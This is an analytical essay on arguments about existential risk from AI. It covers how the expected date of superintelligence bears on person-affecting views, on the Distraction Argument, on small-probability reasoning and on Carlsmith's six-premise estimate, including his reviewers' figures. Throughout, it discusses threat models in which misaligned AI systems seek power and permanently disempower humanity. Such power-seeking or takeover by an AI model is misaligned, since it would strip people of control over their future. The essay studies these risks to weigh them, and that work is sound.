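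On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, a near date is not by itself a reason to slow down. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and if superintelligence could have saved them, each year of delay would mean roughly that many preventable deaths. A distant date removes both the danger and the benefit, since a superintelligence that was certain to arrive only in 2200 would kill or cure almost no one now alive.

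Existing people's interests also differ. Bostrom notes that old or seriously ill people have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people can wait. The children in Dung's example therefore have a stronger reason for caution than their grandparents, even if everyone agrees about the date and the risk.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then possibly pausing before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system, rather than simply going as fast as possible. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy. On the forum LessWrong, a critic warned that people would still quote *Optimal timing for superintelligence* in favour of acceleration. A reply, apparently by Bostrom, said that he would not argue that the person-affecting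 stance is correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His concern is person-affecting and comes with a date, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Bostrom. The two could agree that existing people matter most and still disagree about how large the risk is, how likely waiting is to reduce it, and how much of a gamble is reasonable.

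### The Distraction Argument

Critics also complain that talk about future catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it in two steps. First, the discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
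- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame the discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

Second, if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They accept, for example, that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They also doubt that politicians have neglected present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic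 risks from the largest models.

They also reject the second step, because attention to one problem does not always come at another's expense. Regulating present systems might also reduce the chance of a later catastrophe. They grant that some trade-offs may remain. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data could be a priority for someone worried about current harms but a waste of effort for someone worried about a takeover. Overall, they find the argument largely unsupported, though their evidence consists of examples, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that could have looked different in another country or year.

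Neither step includes a claim about how far away the catastrophe is or how likely it is. The word "future" appears in two of the four effects, but a catastrophe in 2030 would also be in the future. Talk about a disaster that is certain to happen in four years could draw attention away from biased algorithms at least as effectively as talk about an uncertain one in 2200.

However, showing that attention has moved does not show that it should move back. Passengers on a sinking ship are not making a mistake when they stop complaining about the food. To turn the Distraction Argument into a case for ranking present harms higher, critics must add that existential risk deserves less attention than it receives, which they could say is because it is too far away, too unlikely or too hard to influence. A low enough probability would be sufficient at any distance, but distance would be sufficient only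 if the critic also cares mainly about people now alive, discounts later losses or thinks that the work can wait.

Critics mix the two complaints. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasts "tomorrow's AI doomsday" with the risks of today, and a *Washington Post* article that calls the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Evidence that dangerous AI is close would answer a complaint about distance, but Mitchell could accept an early date for superintelligence and still doubt that it would want to kill anyone.

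*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists the two complaints separately. Two speakers argued that a distant or highly uncertain arrival makes the risk less urgent and that the risk should not dominate present priorities. Five argued that other catastrophic threats, such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, are more certain or credible. These counts are too small to establish which complaint is more common, but they do show that some people would rank AI lower even if it had a near date.

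### Whether talk of catastrophe lowers concern about present harms

Part of the Distraction Argument can be tested by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

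Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see similar writing with different content.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Its effects on their ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

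| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, which would be expected if the Distraction Argument were right, narrowly missed the usual threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. But the larger third study found no such fall. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

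This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about present harms. It is weaker evidence about priority, because a participant could rate both kinds of risk highly without deciding which should receive money or legislative time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and for a petition on responsible AI, but their main reported results cover only the ratings.

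Institutions may behave differently from individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A regulator with ten staff, for example, may have to choose between two problems even if the public worries about both.

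Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the date of the catastrophe. To learn whether a date changes how people rank the risk, researchers could warn some participants of a catastrophe in 2035, others of the same catastrophe in 2100, and others without giving a date. They could then ask all participants to divide a fixed budget between preventing the catastrophe and reducing present harms.

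## The view that a small chance of early arrival is enough

Someone can think that dangerous AI will probably not arrive before 2100 and still want precautions now, because nobody can rule out its arrival in 2035. Similarly, a homeowner buys fire insurance even though she does not expect her house to burn down this year. On this view, the case for concern does need a date, but only to state the chance that dangerous AI will arrive by then, and that chance can be low.

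### Chappell's argument

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, sets out a deliberately minimal version. Richard Yetter Chappell, who teaches philosophy at the University of Miami, wrote it in response to other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk. He usually cannot tell whether they think the probability is negligible, or think that people should ignore the risk even though it is not. In shortened form, his argument runs:

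1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops artificial superintelligence. We cannot be confident that it is more than a decade away, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive its arrival.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a highly credible risk that humanity will gradually lose power.
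4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we cannot be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.

Conclusion: AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Premise 1 combines an undated claim, that superintelligence is only a matter of time, with a dated one about the next few years. The conclusion depends on the dated claim, because premise 4 covers only near-term risks. A reader who doubts the undated claim could still accept the 1% figure and reach the same conclusion.

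Chappell supports the 1% mainly by pointing to how little anyone knows. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the mistake of inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have literally no idea how it could go". He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, although when nobody knows how long something will take, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon". But not knowing doesn't justify a figure of 1% either. In the comments on his argument, Chappell adds some evidence that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress in AI, and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon.

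A commenter, fergusq, replied that the chance for any single decade starts far below 1%. In fergusq's view, recent progress does not raise it, because today's language models cannot assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought it was hard to get far below 1%. He reasoned that a 25% chance over the next hundred years, spread evenly, is 2.5% a decade, and a fifth of that is still 0.5%. He acknowledged that 25% might be much too high.

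As a historical warning, Fergusq also noted that Ada Lovelace cautioned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and that another century passed before engineers built the general-purpose computer ENIAC. Chappell answered that Lovelace should have thought rapid progress likelier in her own time than in most decades, but could also have been about 99% sure that it would soon meet an obstacle. If so, the long delay does not show that it would have been wrong in 1843 to give continued rapid progress a 1% chance.

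This makes the claim hard to test. Dung's prediction will be false if humans are still in charge in 2101, but someone with a 1% estimate would expect ten years to pass without superintelligence. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, pointed out that even a person who had said 60% could still believe the estimate was right.

Premise 2 gives no number for the conditional risk. A pilot who is not confident of landing safely might put the chance of a crash at 5% or at 50%. Premise 3 adds a slower route to disempowerment, so the argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly.

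Premise 4 is about how to act under uncertainty. Emergency doctors follow a similar principle when they test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell explains why he does not expect a single objection to reduce the risk to zero. People could estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from humanity's record of survival, the absence of visible alien civilisations, expert opinion, or the arguments about each danger. He does not know which method is best, so he gives some weight to each. Suppose someone gives 80% weight to a method that implies a 0.01% risk this century, 15% to one that implies 1%, and 5% to one that implies 20%. The weighted average is about 1.2%, and most of it comes from the third method, which this person thinks is very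 probably wrong.

Chappell leans towards about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. He considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, and admits that the numbers are "basically made-up". He compares this risk with that of a nuclear reactor, which he would want to have safety engineers even though he puts the chance that a given reactor will fail catastrophically in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000.

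Dung makes the much stronger claim that AI *will* disempower humanity by 2100. If a critic showed that humanity has only a 10% chance of being able to build such AI by then, Dung's prediction would very probably be false. Chappell could accept that figure, because if every decade is equally likely, it amounts to about 1.4% a decade, which is still above the 1% he uses in premise 4. His conclusion can also be true even if humanity will very probably be fine.

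### How large a chance justifies action

Chappell does not say how to match the size of a precaution to the size of the risk. One test is to compare the loss that an action can be expected to prevent with what the action costs, and to act if

*p* × *r* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the arrival probability for the period in question, *r* is the conditional risk, *e* is the share of the risk that the action removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the action in the same units as *L*.

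Suppose that *p* is 10%, *r* is 8% and the action would remove 1% of the risk. Let *L* be the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, which treats every form of disempowerment as being as bad as death. The result is

0.10 × 0.08 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 640,000 expected lives.

The action would almost certainly save nobody. It has a 1-in-12,500 chance of saving everyone, and 640,000 is the average over all the possibilities.

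To compare this with a cost in money, we need a value for a life. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones says US policymakers use, the action would be worth up to $640 billion. If it cost $10 billion, it would pass the test with an arrival probability as low as 0.16%, so a small chance of early arrival can be enough.

The share of the risk that an action removes matters as much as the arrival probability. If the same $10 billion removed only 0.01% of the risk, the arrival probability would have to be about 16% to justify the spending. Fergusq objects to Chappell that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist, and that companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously. If so, extra research may achieve very little, however soon the AI arrives.

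But *e* is the share of the risk that the action removes if dangerous AI does arrive within the period. Research on today's systems and evidence from them are both more likely to apply to AI that arrives soon than to AI that arrives later. So someone who thinks early arrival is very unlikely cannot assume that preparing for it would be useless.

An action can pass the test without being the best use of the money. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000, the same $10 billion would save two million people, about three times the 640,000.

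### When every premise is merely possible

The conditional risk in this example was 8%, but it would be much lower in an argument with five premises that each have a 10% probability given the earlier ones. The first premise gives the arrival probability, and the other four together give the conditional risk. The chance that all five are true is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The arrival probability is still 10%, but the conditional risk is only 0.01%. The action that would have saved 640,000 expected lives would now save about 800.

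For four premises to yield a conditional risk of 8%, each needs a probability of about 53%. A modest probability of arrival is therefore enough only if the other premises are considerably more than merely possible. Chappell's second premise does not settle whether they are. "We cannot be confident that humanity would survive" naturally describes an 8% risk, but a cautious person might say the same about a risk a hundred times smaller.

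Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, objects to a similar pattern in arguments for longtermism. A critic says that some claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence. The defender offers no evidence but gives the claim a small probability, perhaps 1%, and replies that this is enough because the stakes are so high. However, each claim given a probability of 1% divides the expected benefit by 100, so three independent claims divide it by a million. Thorstad thinks that the argument for longtermism might still succeed after one such reduction, depending on the numbers, but probably not after a dozen.

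Thorstad gives Chappell as an example, and Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell said his point was that a critic cannot dismiss a high-stakes hypothesis just by showing that it is probably false. He added that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

Thorstad's arithmetic is right, but it weakens the argument about AI less than it weakens the longtermist one. A longtermist who expects high risk in this century must also claim that the risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there, perhaps for a million years. Otherwise a later catastrophe would soon destroy the long future they hope to protect. Someone who sets *L* at the 8 billion people now alive does not need that claim, but they still need good reasons to think that the AI would be misaligned, seek power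 and win.

### Enough for what?

Whether a small chance is enough depends on the proposed response. Chappell supports investigation and precautions but does not specify what form they should take. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he says that devoting 0.001% of resources to existential risks would be imprudently little, and he also rejects devoting 99.9%. His position is compatible with anything from a few parliamentary hearings to a worldwide ban.

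The table below applies the test to four responses. The costs and effects are invented for illustration, and a life is again valued at $1 million. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe, *p* × *r*, at which each response breaks even.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, such as a public inquiry | $5 million | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
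| Funding for safety research | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| Regulation that slows AI companies | $1 trillion | 5% | 0.25% |
| A worldwide halt to development | $50 trillion | 50% | 1.25% |

If the probability of arrival is 10% and the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 8%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. On these figures, that justifies the inquiry, the research and the regulation, but not the halt. Five premises at 10% each give a chance of 1 in 100,000, which justifies only the inquiry.

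The halt costs 5,000 times as much as the research but would remove 500 times as much of the risk, so the chance of catastrophe needs to be only ten times as high to justify it. An expensive measure can therefore be easier to justify than its price suggests, provided it works. If some countries carried on in secret and the halt removed only 5% of the risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 12.5% to justify it.

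People can also disagree about how much harm regulation would do. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, as Bostrom assumes in his model, must count the deaths it would have prevented during a halt, while someone who thinks slower development would do the economy little harm can lower the estimate. Two people with the same estimate of when AI will arrive could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to regulate it.

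### Whether small probabilities of vast losses should govern decisions

The test multiplies probabilities by losses, so a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. Philosophers illustrate this problem with *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger with no evidence promises to save a trillion trillion lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think the promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves a billion lives in expectation. *Fanaticism* is the view that we should accept conclusions like this and prefer a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge benefit to a certain and substantial one. A critic may suspect that concern about AI depends on the same reasoning.

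One way to resist the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

A risk of a few percent is far above all of these thresholds. Even 0.8% is 800 times Condorcet's threshold, and few people would board a plane with a 0.8% chance of crashing. Some forecasters who are sceptical of AI catastrophe also call a 1% risk high. The objection has more force against an argument in which every premise is merely possible, because the probability of its conclusion could be as low as 1 in 100,000, the level at which Condorcet would disregard a risk.

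A critic could apply the threshold to the chance that an action makes the difference, rather than to the chance of catastrophe. In the example with 640,000 expected lives, the action had a 1 in 12,500 chance of making the difference, which still passes. For a donor who pays for a millionth of the action, the chance is roughly 1 in 12.5 billion, which fails both Condorcet's test and Borel's.

In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill argue that society as a whole would not be fanatical to act on the chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a 1-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Thorstad replies that the probability can fall below even Monton's limit if the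 argument also depends on radical claims about the distant future and disputed philosophical claims. This is a bigger problem for arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people than for the argument about people now alive.

The mugging also differs from the AI case because the mugger can promise any number of lives. Chappell responds by treating larger promises as proportionately less believable. An AI takeover today could kill at most about 8 billion people, and advocates cannot raise that number to make up for a lack of evidence.

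Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even if a model that deserves 99% confidence implies that they are low. He allows an exception where an opposite possibility cancels the first. Thorstad pursues this exception using the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. For every god who rewards belief, a critic can name another who punishes it, and the dispute can only be settled by arguing about how likely each god is. His deliberately silly example is a future dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time.

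The opposite possibility is much more credible for AI than for Carol, because AI's early arrival might bring the cures in Bostrom's model. That possibility hardly counts against safety research, which would also make the good outcome more likely, but it does count against a halt.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. They think even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, such as spending orders of magnitude more on prevention and considering a stop to AI development. They object that nobody has an adequate basis for either number.

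They consider three ways forecasters could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers work from past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction by AI. We can learn very little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can combine theory with observation, estimating how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and governance. Forecasters can also rely on judgement, but they disagree enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it close to zero.

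Track records cannot show whose estimates of small risks to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

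Critics of this view also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. In their view, a government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would be asking companies and users to give up real benefits because of a guess.

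The evidence that the estimates are unreliable is strong, but the step from a 1% risk to drastic measures is weaker because it leaves out each measure's downsides and how well it works. On the illustrative figures above, a 1% risk would justify the research and the regulation but not the halt.

Several writers reply that inaction relies on a probability too. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and asks by how much. Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, argues that people who decline to estimate something usually end up giving it no weight. He was writing about charitable giving,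 but the point also applies to governments. If a government decides by expected costs and benefits and turns down the research in the table, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 800.

The reply works only against people who decide that way. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Chappell's essay, says that someone who finds every estimate arbitrary can suspend judgement and choose on other grounds. One such ground is Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A person could accept this principle without believing that the risk is low.

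That principle gives no comparable reason to refuse an inquiry or a research programme, which restrict nobody's use of AI. An inquiry also doesn't require a reliable estimate. On the table's figures, it would be worth its cost at any chance of catastrophe between 0.01% and 10%, while a halt would be worth its cost only above 1.25%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay said such policies should also help if the risk is high, but an inquiry that removed 0.01% of a 10% risk would leave almost all of it in place.

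## How the probability of arrival multiplies through an argument

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. He then multiplied the six probabilities to get the chance that all the premises are true by 2070. Only the first premise is directly about when APS systems arrive, so we can use his probabilities to work out how much of his estimate depends on the date.

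### Carlsmith's original figures

These are his figures from 2021, with a short name for each premise:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| Serious damage: some seek power and do great harm | 65% | 13.5% |
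| Disempowerment: humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this destroys humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and investigations at Open Philanthropy. He did not defend the figure in the report, and he encouraged readers with different forecasts to use their own numbers.

His remaining doubts are mostly about what people and AI systems would do. Incentives to build APS systems might be weak because groups of specialised programs could do most of the work without forming one. Alignment might be easy enough in practice, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. Serious damage would require people to respond badly to earlier, smaller accidents. Even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far short of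 humanity losing control of the world.

Suppose we knew that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. The first factor would rise to 100%, and if the other five stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%, about 1.5 times the original figure. No evidence about arrival could raise the first factor further.

Lowering the probability of arrival, by contrast, can bring the product close to zero. An arrival probability of 10% gives a product of 0.8%, and one of 1% gives 0.08%. A critic can therefore remove almost all of Carlsmith's estimated risk by 2070 by showing that the technology is far away, whereas evidence that it is close can add less than three percentage points.

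Three points is small compared with Carlsmith's other uncertainty. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that its 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Of those 95 percentage points, 35 cover cases where nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and 60 cover cases where people can build them but no such catastrophe follows by then. The 35 points include every case in which the systems arrive after 2070, so they give no reason for optimism about what happens after that date.

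### The revision to above 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate for 2070 had risen above 10%. He kept that figure in a shorter version of the report, written as a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*.

The note gives no new probabilities for the separate premises, but a change of mind about arrival cannot explain the increase by itself, since even certainty about arrival yields only 7.9%. Carlsmith had also said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises, but adding two points gives 9.9%, still just short of the new estimate.

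*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a written exchange between Soares and Carlsmith, contains one possible explanation. Carlsmith says he has been thinking about revising the disempowerment figure, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be worlds in which it takes over completely. Doubling that figure from 40% to 80% would raise the product to 10.3% without changing the probability of arrival.

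News about arrival can also change more than one factor. Someone who sees companies competing to build AI agents may conclude both that APS systems are close and that the incentives to build them are strong. Setting both factors to 100% gives a product of 9.9%.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report. The questionnaire they received, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, describes the conclusion under review as an existential catastrophe "before 2070". Carlsmith published the figures of twelve reviewers, which appear below in order of arrival probability, with his own for comparison:

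| Reviewer | Arrival | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
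| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
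| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |

Soares worked mainly with a three-premise version of the argument, and his overall figure comes from that version. He chose the six figures in his row quickly, for comparison.

The two reviewers with the lowest overall estimates both thought arrival by 2070 was more likely than Carlsmith did. One, an anonymous computer scientist, was almost certain of it. The other, Thorstad, put it at 75% but gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, which fits the objection to claims about power-seeking that Thorstad raised again in 2026.

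Even if we leave those two out, arrival accounts for the smaller part of the disagreement. The remaining arrival figures differ by a factor of nine, from 10% to 90%. The product of the other five factors differs by a factor of about sixty, from 1.4% for Garfinkel to 81% for Soares. (Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, so this comparison leaves out his later factors.)

Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, also disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the later steps. He estimated the probabilities himself before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3% by 2070, which he later revised to about 4%. He attributed the difference between his result and Carlsmith's to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and thought it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

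### Wallace's figures

The date makes a very large difference to the estimate of one reviewer, the philosopher David Wallace. He put the overall risk at 2%, less than half of Carlsmith's figure, because he gave arrival by 2070 a probability of only 10%. The overall figure alone can therefore make him look more sceptical of the rest of the argument than he is.

Since Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, the fairest comparison stops at disempowerment. His probability of disempowerment by 2070 is

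10% × 80% × 30% × 95% × 75% = 1.7%,

against 5.4% for Carlsmith. Without the arrival factor, Wallace's figure is 17% and Carlsmith's is 8.3%, so their order reverses. Wallace also draws level with Levinstein and overtakes Nanda:

| Reviewer | Disempowerment by 2070 | Without the arrival factor |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein | 12.7% | 16.9% |
| Nanda | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Anonymous 1 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
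| Wallace | 1.7% | 17.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The right-hand column is the risk if APS systems arrive by 2070. Reading it as the risk if they ever arrive would assume that the later factors are the same for systems that arrive after 2070, but the reviewers answered questions about the period before then.

This matters most for Wallace, who thought arrival by 2070 very unlikely, so his 17% applies to a world where AI progress has surprised him. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build APS systems at all. If he is right, developers who build them in 2120 may succeed partly because they have learned how such goals work, and they might find alignment easier than his figures suggest. The table therefore shows that Wallace's low estimate for 2070 depends on his timeline, but not that he is more worried than Carlsmith about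 AI in the long run.

### Why deleting the arrival factor is not enough

Deleting the factor also treats arrival as certain, although people might never build such systems. To avoid both assumptions, we can divide the future into periods and add up the risk from each:

total risk = *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + *a*₃*c*₃ + …

Here *a* is the probability that AI of the relevant kind first arrives in a given period, and *c* is the conditional risk for AI that arrives then. Suppose someone holds these views:

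| When AI arrives | Arrival probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 2041 to 2070 | 35% | 7% | 2.45% |
| After 2070 | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| Never | 10% | – | 0% |

AI that arrives by 2070 contributes 7.0 percentage points of the 7.7% total risk over all time. If this person instead estimated the long-run risk by deleting the arrival factor, they would divide 7.0% by 65% and get 10.7%. Allowing for the 10% chance that AI never arrives would reduce this to 9.6%. Both answers are too high because they assume late AI is as dangerous as early AI.

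Deleting the arrival factor can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the conditional risk is 5% for AI that arrives by 2040, still 7% for AI that arrives between 2040 and 2070, and 15% for AI that arrives after 2070. The total risk is again 7.7%, but only 4.0 percentage points of it come from AI that arrives by 2070. Deleting the arrival factor now gives 6.1%, or 5.5% after allowing for the chance that AI never arrives.

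These two people agree about when AI will arrive and about the eventual risk. One expects nearly all the danger to come from AI built by 2070, while the other expects about half to come from AI built later. Anyone who puts a probability on an undated conclusion therefore still needs an opinion about how the danger depends on when AI arrives.

### Why conditional risk might depend on the date

The main reason to expect the risk to fall is that a later arrival gives researchers more time to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith explains his figure for alignment difficulty partly by noting that developers using present methods do not directly control or understand a system's objectives, but he adds that fifty years is a long time to make progress on this.

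Soares is far more pessimistic, but he agrees that time would help. In the three-premise version, he gives an 85% chance that AI arrives by 2070, 95% that alignment is difficult and 95% that the misaligned systems cause a catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. That leaves a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070, and 15 of those percentage points come from AI not arriving by then. Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AI with human-level general abilities arrived after 2070. According to a summary of Soares's reply, he would give humanity much better odds.

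Soares puts the risk at about 90% if AI arrives by 2070. He gave no figure for later arrival, but his reply shows that he would not use 90% for it.

How much extra years help depends on when the useful research happens. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years of work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide real data. Soares expects a short, chaotic period between the first sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, with too little time to solve alignment. If researchers can do most of the important work only once such systems exist, delaying them from 2040 to 2070 adds thirty years of less useful preparation and might lower the conditional risk only slightly.

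The risk might also rise. Carlsmith lists the number of relevant actors among the main factors that make dangerous deployment more likely, because developers differ in caution and a careless one can put pressure on the rest. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, more groups will be able to build APS systems soon after the first one appears. Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, thought Carlsmith's breakdown leads readers to underestimate this problem because it encourages them to ask whether a particular set of systems will take over, when humanity needs to reach a situation in which nobody deploys a system that would.

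If AI arrives later, computers might also control more of the world's factories, weapons and infrastructure, which would make a takeover easier. It is uncertain whether these dangers outweigh the benefit of more research, and the answer could differ between a delay of ten years and one of two hundred.

A deadline also lowers the conditional risk, because AI that arrives shortly before the deadline has little time to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, in the first example above, that disempowerment always happens 15 years after the AI arrives, and that arrivals between 2041 and 2070 are spread evenly. Half of those arrivals would then be too late to cause disempowerment by 2070. The probability of disempowerment by then would fall from 7.0% to 5.7%, but the eventual risk would still be 7.7%.

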